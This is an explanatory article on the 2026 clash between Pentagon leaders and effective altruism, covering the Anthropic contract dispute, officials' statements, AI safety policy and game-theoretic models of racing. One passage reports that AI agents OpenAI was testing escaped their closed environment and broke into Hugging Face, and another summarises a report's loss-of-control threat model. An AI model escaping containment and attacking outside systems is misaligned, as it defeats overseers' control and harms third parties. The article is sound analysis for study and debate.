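# Why US defence officials criticise effective altruism and fear of AI catastrophe

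## Effective altruism, fear of AI catastrophe and the security establishment

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can, counting everyone's interests equally. In 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, attacked the movement. In mid-September, an official account of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

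Many effective altruists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, and they want policy to guard against these risks. The US defence officials who criticise them say that such caution would make the United States lose its lead in military AI.

### How a charity movement came to AI

Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. The founders thought one could calculate which charity saves the most lives per dollar. They drew on a 1972 argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer that a stranger's distance from a donor has no bearing on the donor's duty to help. In 2011 Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, set up a joint organisation and voted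 to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Effective altruists often choose among causes by asking how much good a solution would do (importance), how much of the problem extra resources would solve (tractability) and how little other people already spend on it (neglectedness). Some of the earliest and best-known groups chose global health, particularly malaria prevention and deworming. Many effective altruists still work on global health or on the treatment of farm animals.

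Others applied the same test to the distant future. Longtermism is the view that people who will live centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, so improving their prospects is a moral priority. Suppose the future could hold 10<sup>16</sup> people if nothing cuts it short. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves ten billion lives in expectation, which is more than everyone now alive. Effective altruists rarely make the argument this starkly, and MacAskill has warned that such crude calculations are almost always wrong when they seem to justify doing harm. But even a much weaker version makes existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) look important and neglected.

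AI became a higher priority for effective altruists partly because of people who had worried about it before the movement had a name. In the late 2000s the charity evaluators and pledgers began to mix with the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. Members of these three groups worried about alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. A poorly aligned chatbot gives bad answers, but if a system far more capable than people were poorly aligned, nobody might be able to correct it or switch it off.

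Many people who fear AI catastrophe have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are building the technology. Nolan and Forlini attribute this to a belief that AI could both greatly advance humanity and do great harm, and that safety research is the way to get the benefit without the harm. Effective altruism's approach to careers also helps explain it. An effective altruist choosing a job compares the good she would do in it with the good the next-best applicant would do. If a laboratory will hire someone anyway, a person who cares about safety can reason that she would change the outcome more by joining than by staying away. The main objection is that she would also help the laboratory develop AI faster, and effective altruists disagree about how much weight to give this.

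A few very rich donors helped effective altruism grow well beyond Oxford, but its members are not representative of the wider population. In a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, about 70% of members leaned left, nearly 69% were men and the average age was 32. This makes effective altruists an easy political target for a Republican administration, whatever the merits of their views on AI.

### Membership, belief and policy

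Critics of effective altruism tend to conflate belonging to the movement, thinking an AI catastrophe is possible, and wanting AI development slowed. Many people fit only one of these descriptions.

José González, a Swedish musician, signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2017 and has given a tenth of his income away since. The pledge commits him to supporting effective charities but doesn't require him to hold any view on AI. Bill Gates began large-scale philanthropy years before effective altruism existed. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but a few weeks earlier he had said publicly that a pause in development would not solve the problem. Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-American AI scientist, wants slower development to protect people whom AI already harms. She regards extinction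 scenarios as a distraction and has condemned effective altruists for putting their own concerns above racism and colonialism.

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative name for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. It describes a belief, and on its own implies neither a movement nor a policy. Safety advocates are people and organisations that want stronger protection against AI catastrophe. Many of them would reject the "doomer" label because they think a catastrophe is unlikely but too serious to ignore. Effective accelerationists are at the opposite end of the debate and hold that slowing technology down is more dangerous than anything AI might do.

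Fear of AI catastrophe is also far more common than effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Three years earlier, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quoted a poll in which 61% thought AI a threat to humanity's future. The pollsters asked different questions, so the two figures do not show a trend, but both are much too high for fear of AI to indicate that someone is an effective altruist. In Nolan and Forlini's reading, Trump and other opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit this wider anxiety before it leads to legislation.

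### Who speaks for US defence

Hegseth, as secretary, heads the Pentagon and answers to the president. Michael oversees research and engineering across the department and is its chief technology officer, so his job includes military AI. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a civilian secretary who works under Hegseth and recruits, trains and equips its forces. The Navy secretary is also responsible for the Marine Corps, and the Air Force secretary for the Space Force. These service secretaries count as defence officials when they speak about AI.

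The president's AI advisers are not defence officials. They belong to the White House and command nobody in the armed forces, but the two groups are easy to confuse because they often discuss the same subjects in the same terms. One such adviser is David Sacks, an investor whom Trump chose in December 2024 to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Vice President JD Vance, discussed below, is not a defence official either.

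The Pentagon buys AI, so a company whose ideas the under secretary criticises may lose a contract, whereas criticism from a White House adviser is a political problem. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military work, and in December 2025 Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models. It started with Google's Gemini, followed by OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Court filings of June 2026 revealed that a government version of Grok ran inside the Maven system during operations against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Anthropic's Claude had also run on secure military servers, until a dispute with the Pentagon over the limits Anthropic placed on its use.

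### How the concern entered security policy

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom the Center described as the two most cited computer scientists, headed the list of signatories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. A few signatories came from the security field, including Christine Parthemore of the Council on Strategic Risks and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

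The signatories made it possible for officials to mention extinction without embarrassment, because officials could now cite the people building the technology. The signatories did not propose a law, an agency or a pause.

That autumn President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required large AI developers to share safety tests with the government and agencies to write standards for testing, as Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) explained on the legal site Lawfare. In November Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test advanced models. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department.

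*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the State Department paid for but did not endorse, gives the bluntest account of the fear. According to TIME, the department commissioned it in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology, under a federal contract worth $250,000. The work took thirteen months and included conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and AI laboratories. The report warns of catastrophic risks "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". TIME covered that warning under the headline *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

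Harris and colleagues make a security argument that does not depend on longtermism. They argue that competition pushes laboratories to spend on capability at the expense of safety and security, which could lead to disaster in two ways. A rival could steal a poorly secured advanced model and turn it against the United States, which they call weaponisation. Or a laboratory could lose control of its own system if the system's alignment fails and it is too capable for anyone to contain. The spread of AI capabilities makes both more likely.

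They proposed that the executive branch first impose interim safeguards within one to three years, including export controls on the AI supply chain, and use the time gained to draw up warning indicators and contingency plans and to fund safety research. Congress would then create an agency with power to license AI development, and establish civil and criminal liability. Treaties and an international inspection agency would follow. They based the strictness of the rules on what they called the breakout timeline, the time an actor starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the best existing one. Their example rules aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, on worst-case assumptions. They also wanted the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with jail as a possible penalty.

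Harris and colleagues admitted that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that too much regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness. Congress never created the licensing agency. Still, the government-funded report brought human extinction into the ordinary vocabulary of national security, alongside theft, proliferation and early warning.

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, issued on 24 October 2024, had more force because it was an instruction to federal agencies. Within 180 days, and provided the companies cooperated, the US AI Safety Institute was to test at least two frontier models (the most advanced of their time) before their release. It was to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The National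 Security Agency was to run classified cyber tests, and the Department of Energy was to test models for nuclear risks.

Biden told the Pentagon and several other agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. He also put the Pentagon on a working group that would recommend changes to the rules for buying AI, including objective measures of a system's safety. The Pentagon was under these orders less than two years before its leaders denounced effective altruism.

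In the memorandum, Biden's staff warned that without "responsible speed" the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", and they wanted more computing power and more foreign talent. Trump's officials later relied on the same fear of falling behind. Unlike them, Biden's staff counted testing as part of how the country would lead. The weak point was that the tests were voluntary.

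### The turn of 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vance told delegates at an international AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). His subject was "AI opportunity", and he said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Vance's speech changed no rules, but it showed allies that Washington now regarded heavy regulation as the larger danger. It also gave American officials a contemptuous way of talking about caution, which some of them would take further.

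Three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons.

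The *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, also retains safety work despite the rhetoric. The administration set out to remove regulations, consider a state's AI rules when distributing federal money, and speed up the building of AI infrastructure. But the plan keeps national security assessments of AI models and measures against biological threats, and it prioritises evaluations and interpretability, which is research into how a model arrives at its outputs. The administration dropped the part of the 2023–2024 programme that would have bound companies by law or the United States by international agreement.

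Safety-minded analysts were therefore less hostile to the plan than the speeches suggest. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the plan's goals for AI security research and export controls, and worried mainly about whether agencies with shrinking resources could carry them out. Part of the security establishment also remained worried about AI risks after the White House changed its tone. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank that works largely on defence, called the existing arrangements insufficient. It said that a handful of companies held most of the expertise, that the government was "playing catch-up", and that voluntary information-sharing would probably weaken as companies had more to lose from openness.

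The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a later order, Executive Order 14409 on AI "innovation and security", as a significant shift in the government's approach. It also announces a project for autumn 2026 that proposes strengthening the order with independent assessment of frontier models.

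## What defence officials have said

### The dispute over contracts

Defence officials complained about AI products before they complained about effective altruism. In January 2026 Hegseth rejected AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". That month he also signed a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, as The Cipher Brief reported in *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. An official could share his objection to what models refuse to do without having any opinion on effective altruism or human extinction.

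By late February, defence officials' criticism had come to focus on Anthropic, which was negotiating with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use Claude. The Pentagon insisted on a contract term allowing it to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would not give up limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the technology news site TNW (2026), he refused the Pentagon's term because American law permits domestic surveillance.

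The Pentagon set a deadline of Friday 27 February. Bovenizer (2026), in *Pentagon calls Anthropic CEO a "liar" with a "god-complex"*, reported how the department insulted Amodei as the deadline arrived. The insults concern his character and have no bearing on what the contract should permit.

Hegseth announced the break that day in a post on X, which the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Department of War* reproduces in full. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while it tried to "strong-arm" the military into submission. Later in the post, he changed the movement's name to "defective altruism".

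Hegseth's post is mostly about control, with little on effective altruism. He demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose and accused the company of wanting "veto power" over military operations. He argued that the president and the American people decide what the armed forces do, not unelected technology executives. This is a real argument about who should command, and it does not depend on effective altruism. Hegseth did not explain how the philosophy had led Anthropic to its two limits, but used its name to suggest that the company's stated motives were a pretence.

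In the same post, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation restricts the supplier's use in defence work. He also told every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. The Pentagon itself could keep using the company's services for up to six months while it moved to a "more patriotic" supplier.

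Forum readers disagreed about what the attack meant for them. One had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Another thought effective altruism had a public relations problem with about half of the American political spectrum, and that other members were making it worse.

Hegseth wrote the "sanctimonious rhetoric" line during a contract dispute, more than six months before the heads of the largest AI companies asked for a slowdown. Nolan and Forlini quoted it again in September without giving its date, beside slogans from that month, so readers could easily mistake it for part of the later campaign against AI "doom".

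In July Michael attacked Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had earlier helped to design Trump's AI Action Plan at the White House. Michael called him the "supreme village idiot" of AI and said there was a gap of about 40 points between Ball's IQ and what Ball thought it was, as Axios reported in *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*.

The dispute was over Chinese AI models. Ball had predicted that the administration would eventually make it legally risky for companies to use them. He argued that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had already sent regulated companies a message by blocking their own staff from using Chinese AI. Michael replied that those bans came from a "democratic process" and not a "Deep State scheme". Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules that serve its own interests, since OpenAI would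 gain from limits on its Chinese competitors. Ball answered that he had been making a prediction and did not think the policy was a good idea.

This quarrel did not involve effective altruism or human extinction, and it matters mainly for judging Michael's other remarks. He was as scornful of an architect of Trump's own AI policy as the Pentagon had been of Amodei, so his tone alone is weak evidence of what he thinks about any philosophy.

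### The call for a slowdown and the Pentagon's answer

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within about ten years. TNW reported on 10 September that Michael had dismissed Coxon's post as "fear of data centers, fear of change". Michael also repeated the February demand without mentioning effective altruism, saying that the Pentagon needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". He suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms.

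Two days later Amodei published an essay calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing or timing frontier AI development, usually by agreement among companies or states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slowdown. Defence officials could no longer treat fear of AI catastrophe as the eccentricity of one difficult supplier, because the heads of four leading laboratories were now calling for slower progress, and three of those laboratories had models on the Pentagon's own platform.

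The Pentagon replied within three days, this time mainly targeting effective altruism. The X account of Michael's office, the Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised in the same post that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". AI dominance is the administration's name for its goal of a clear and lasting US lead in AI, including military AI. Another post from the account began "No dooming" and ended "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

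Michael made the same attack in person on Fox News, saying that effective altruism and the push for AI safety come from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner (2026) quoted the remark on 15 September in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Nolan and Forlini add that he called the ideology "dangerous", but do not say when or where. In the sentence Scribner quotes, Michael does not say what he finds dystopian. He could have meant the future that effective altruists fear, the controls that some of them would accept to prevent it, or their habit of weighing people not yet born against the living.

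Mother Jones, a left-wing magazine, quotes a more specific passage from a Fox appearance around the same time. Michael said that the movement was spending money in Washington, "directly and indirectly", and that more would follow. He said the promoters of "extinction, death-cult-like philosophies" were part of this effort, which he called a "coordinated campaign" to frighten people into irrational decisions that would benefit some established companies. Apart from the insults, these are factual claims that can be investigated by looking at lobbying records and at which companies would gain from the rules that safety advocates propose.

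Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, responded to the call for a slowdown without insults. He told *Politico* that winning the AI race and staying ahead is probably among the most important tasks the United States has, for both military and economic reasons, and that the country must not lose. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported his remarks alongside a reply from Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator. Blumenthal said that an AI system that escapes control, breaks into websites and damages other systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. He said the department was very good at assessing risks but accused it of avoiding that responsibility so far.

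Blumenthal's worry had a recent precedent. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of models and datasets. Meink's point and Blumenthal's are compatible, because a country can have urgent reasons to lead in a technology and still be in danger from its own systems. The dispute is therefore over whether the Pentagon can reduce that danger without losing time.

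Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the most measured answer. He spoke at a Punchbowl News event on 23 September, hours before Chinese president Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that he acknowledged "there are risks with any technology" but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) also reports the disarmament remark. Stanley said that American companies were ahead and would stay there, and that the Pentagon wanted to harness their lead. He cited GenAI.mil as evidence of how fast the department was moving, saying that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department had used AI before the platform launched.

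Stanley admitted that there were risks and did not mention effective altruism. His metaphor assumes that the United States would slow down alone. It applies to a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same day, which would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. But Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. Opposing a pause that both countries observed would require a further argument, for example that China would cheat.

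### The September campaign and the White House

Writing for the news site Semafor on 17 September, Gold (2026) presented the Pentagon's posts as part of a wider campaign by the Trump administration, which she said was casting effective altruists as "the enemy". Her article, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, used a post from the account of Michael's office as an illustration. Mother Jones reported that the account had also shared memes from QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory.

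Newspapers and commentators also criticised effective altruism. The *New York Post* described effective altruists as "woke elitists" and globalists, and noted that Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown had connections to the movement. It then ran a story about the private life of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Mother Jones* judged that the *Post* barely discussed his work. Fox News and The Free Press also published warnings about the movement. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon arranged any of this coverage.

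In September, Trump called AI fears a "hoax" in several posts. He commands the armed forces, but he was speaking for the White House, and the posts gave the Pentagon no orders. On Truth Social he compared the fears to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. In another post he claimed that the people who say AI will destroy the world had said the same about climate change, and would turn out to be working for others who do not have America's interests at heart. He wrote that the only "guardrail" AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over".

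Trump denies that the danger exists, which Meink and Stanley did not do in their replies. He also argues that China would benefit if the United States restricted AI, which could be true even if the danger were real. Nolan and Forlini report another motive, a fear within the administration that slower AI development could bring down a stock market that AI companies have pushed up. None of the defence officials gave that reason.

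Other people around the president criticised the movement by name. Sacks, who now advises the White House from outside, called groups linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a memo against the movement circulated in the White House in the week of 21 September. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House, wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the people who had built its network. Amodei has said that he is not a member of the movement.

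The memo at least gives a reason that the Pentagon's slogan leaves out. Its author complained that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens" and "future hypothetical people over the living". The wording is unfair, because counting everyone's interests equally does not put foreigners first. But a government that gives its own citizens priority does disagree with a movement that refuses to, and "Americanism" could be shorthand for that disagreement. The disagreement doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, since an AI catastrophe would kill Americans too.

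If the campaign was meant to calm the public, there is no sign that it worked. Nolan and Forlini observed on 23 September that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The Hugging Face attack and the companies' own warnings were in the news at the same time, so the campaign may have had little effect either way.

### Targets and reasons

The table sorts the defence officials' statements by target. A statement counts as giving a reason if someone could dispute it with evidence or argument, and as a label otherwise.

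| Target | Speaker and date (2026) | Wording | Reason or label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The philosophy | Hegseth, 27 February | "sanctimonious rhetoric" | Label |
| The philosophy | Michael's office, mid-September | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Label |
| The philosophy | Michael on Fox News, by 15 September | "pretty dystopian" | Label |
| The philosophy | Michael on Fox News, about September | "coordinated campaign" | Reason: lobbying money, and gains for established companies |
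| Belief in catastrophe | Michael, by 10 September | "fear of change" | Label |
| Belief in catastrophe | Michael's office, September | "No dooming" | Reason, in a slogan: whoever wins AI wins |
| Belief in catastrophe | Meink, September | A race the country cannot lose (paraphrase) | Reason: military and economic strength |
| Belief in catastrophe | Stanley, 23 September | "unilateral disarmament" | Reason: the US would give up its lead over China |
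| A supplier's conditions | Hegseth, January | "won't allow you to fight wars" | Reason: the military needs tools that work in war |
| A supplier's conditions | Hegseth, 27 February | "veto power" | Reason: elected leaders command the armed forces |
| A supplier's conditions | Michael, by 10 September | "in an unconstrained way" | Reason: markets and talks can deal with harms |
| A person | The Pentagon, late February | "liar", "god-complex" | Label |
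| A person | Michael, July | "supreme village idiot" | Label |

Officials gave reasons when they discussed contracts and China, but mostly just applied labels to effective altruism. The one exception was Michael's remark about a "coordinated campaign", which concerned the movement's money and influence rather than its ideas. In the statements in the table, no official disputes how effective altruists choose among causes or the case for longtermism.

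The statements about catastrophe are also narrower than they seem. Meink and Stanley were responding to a proposal to slow down, and someone could reject that proposal and still believe the danger is real. Only Michael's remark about Coxon addressed the fear itself. He suggested why people are afraid, but that does not settle whether they are right to be.

Officials have little room for argument in a post on X or a few minutes on television, and people often use a label as shorthand for a case they have made elsewhere. Hegseth's February post, for example, combined a serious claim about civilian command with a pun.

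### Disagreement inside the government

Several officials, including Michael, were more worried about AI than the slogans suggest. In June, after Trump signed an executive order on AI, Michael said that the weaponisation of AI models was concerning and that companies had a responsibility to protect their models from exploitation, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). Weaponisation was one of the two routes to disaster that Harris and colleagues had described in their report for the State Department. Michael's view is compatible with his demand for unconstrained use, because he wants safeguards against America's enemies and objects to restrictions on its armed forces. But both demands apply to the same models, so a company that builds a model to refuse dangerous requests has to decide whether the refusals also apply to a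 military customer.

Vice President Vance had scorned "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, but in May he warned graduating cadets at the Air Force Academy not to "submit" to AI, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*. He was talking about who makes decisions in war, which is also at issue in any limit on autonomous weapons. In September, however, he and Trump both questioned the sincerity of the companies asking for a slowdown.

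Some uniformed officers also wanted more caution. In the same week as Vance's speech, the Associated Press contrasted their doubts with the department's push to put AI on the battlefield (*As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution*, 2026).

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the agency responsible for the Pentagon's networks and commands its cyber defence, said that the department had seen a tenfold rise in cyber vulnerabilities as AI advanced and had put off maintaining its systems for too long. His warning first appeared in the *Washington Post*, and Türkiye Gazetesi later covered it in *Yapay zekâ Pentagon'u köşeye sıkıştırdı*. Safety advocates can cite his claim that faster AI has already made the Pentagon less secure, while their critics can cite the cybersecurity experts in the same report who considered this weakness more urgent than the debate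 about human survival.

Trump himself left some room for oversight. In a post proposing an "AI Force", he promised to cherish and help the technology but added that "we will also be looking for BAD", as Graham (2026) reported in *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry*. This suggests that he doesn't consider all of AI's dangers a hoax. Most likely, he dismisses the idea of AI taking over but accepts that people may misuse it.

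The administration was also inconsistent about Anthropic. Curi and Caputo note that some officials had at times set aside their complaints about the company. Others kept their distance for reasons unrelated to policy. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

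Hegseth had called his February decision final, but the Pentagon missed his six-month deadline for carrying it out, which passed in late August. In September, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month, according to TNW.

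## The argument that caution loses the race

The fullest official case for speed is a six-page Department of War (2026) memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth sent to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January, seven weeks before the break with Anthropic. He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that "speed wins", because he expected the race in military AI to go on for years. The memorandum does not mention effective altruism or human extinction.

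### What Hegseth ordered in January

Hegseth created seven "pace-setting projects", whose leaders report monthly to the deputy secretary and to Michael. The projects had six months to give a first demonstration. In Swarm Forge, elite units work with technology companies on new ways of fighting with and against AI. In Agent Network, engineers develop AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The other four are GenAI.mil and projects on simulation, deterrence and office work.

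His general rules matter more for the argument about caution. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and told Michael to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also ordered contracts to include the language on lawful use that Anthropic later refused.

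Hegseth wanted his officials to assume that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. If he meant the alignment of AI systems, he was telling commanders to field models that may not do what their users intend, because waiting for better ones is more dangerous. He may instead have meant agreement among the department's own offices, since the sentence appears in a paragraph about adoption rates and deployment speed, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that fit together. He did not estimate either risk or say when the risk of haste would become the larger one.

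Michael said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Hegseth was mostly describing a race to adopt AI. He wanted soldiers to have the commercial laboratories' latest models. The laboratory heads who called for pacing in September wanted to slow the development of more capable models, which is a different goal. A general could want every unit to use today's best model by next month and also want its successor to come later. A 30-day deadline would even be easier to meet if new models appeared less often. The memorandum supports a case against pacing only if China would use the delay to catch up with the laboratories on which the Pentagon depends. Meink and Trump assumed something like this when they rejected a slowdown.

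### The argument in four premises

The argument against slowing down then goes like this:

1. AI gives the country that leads in it a decisive or lasting military advantage.
2. China will not slow down if the United States does.
3. Caution costs time, and so lowers America's chance of leading.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the extra risk of disaster that comes with speed.

If all four are true, the United States should not slow down. No official has set out the case this way, but it is a fair reconstruction of what several have said. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as saying that if China led in AI "nothing else would matter".

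The argument only requires that moving faster removes more danger than it adds. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much danger moving faster could add before the argument fails.

Suppose an American victory is worth 1, a defeat 0.3 and a disaster 0. Suppose also that, if no disaster happens, the United States has a 70% chance of winning with speed and a 50% chance with caution. Caution carries a 2% chance of disaster, so its expected value is 0.98 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.637. If speed carries a chance *d* of disaster, its expected value is (1 − *d*) × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 0.79 × (1 − *d*). The two values are equal when *d* is about 19%, so under these assumptions speed is the better choice even if it makes disaster nine times as likely.

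That result depends heavily on how bad defeat is.

| Score for defeat | Chance of disaster up to which speed is better |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as disaster) | 30% |
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 4% |

The score therefore depends heavily on what counts as a disaster. Defeat by China could reasonably score 0.3 or less if disaster means a terrible accident with a weapon. But if it means human extinction, a score of 0.3 implies that a world in which China leads in AI is closer in value to extinction than to an American victory, which few people would say on reflection. A longtermist would put most defeats very near 1, except perhaps one that led to a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

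How much speed improves the chance of victory matters just as much. If hurrying raised that chance from 50% to only 55%, the limit with defeat valued at 0.3 would fall from 19% to 7%.

### When the rival responds

The calculation so far treats China's behaviour as fixed. But the 70% chance holds only while China is careful. If China hurries too, the odds go back to 50% and the danger has grown for nothing. Suppose the chance of disaster is 12% when one country hurries and 15% when both do. The outcomes are then worth this much to the United States:

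| | Defeat scores 0.3 | Defeat scores 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| US hurries, China careful | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US careful, China hurries | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Both hurry | 0.55 | 0.68 |

If defeat is worth 0.3, the United States does better by hurrying, whatever China does. If China is in the same position, both hurry and get 0.55, although both would get 0.64 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by breaking a promise to be careful, even when it knows the other will keep its promise, so an agreement would need penalties.

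With defeat at 0.6, the United States does best to be careful if China is careful and to hurry if China hurries. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together unless one of them runs off after a hare. Neither country wants to cheat, but each is afraid that the other will. With these numbers, the United States does better by being careful only if it is at least about 83% sure that China will be careful too. Good information is therefore more important than penalties in a stag hunt.

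Being careful while the rival hurries is the worst outcome in both games, which supports Stanley's objection to "unilateral disarmament". The games differ in whether a mutual slowdown could last. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute it. They argue that racing is against a country's own interest, and that its advocates overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race.

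An older and more detailed model treats caution as a matter of degree. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. For each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If another team's success is worth 0.3, the enmity is therefore 0.7.

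Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and turning a defeat into a win is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is enmity. But with *n* teams, it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). With two teams and µ set at 1, an enmity of 0.7 leads to a 29% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.4 (a defeat score of 0.6), the formula gives a safety level above the maximum, so the teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero.

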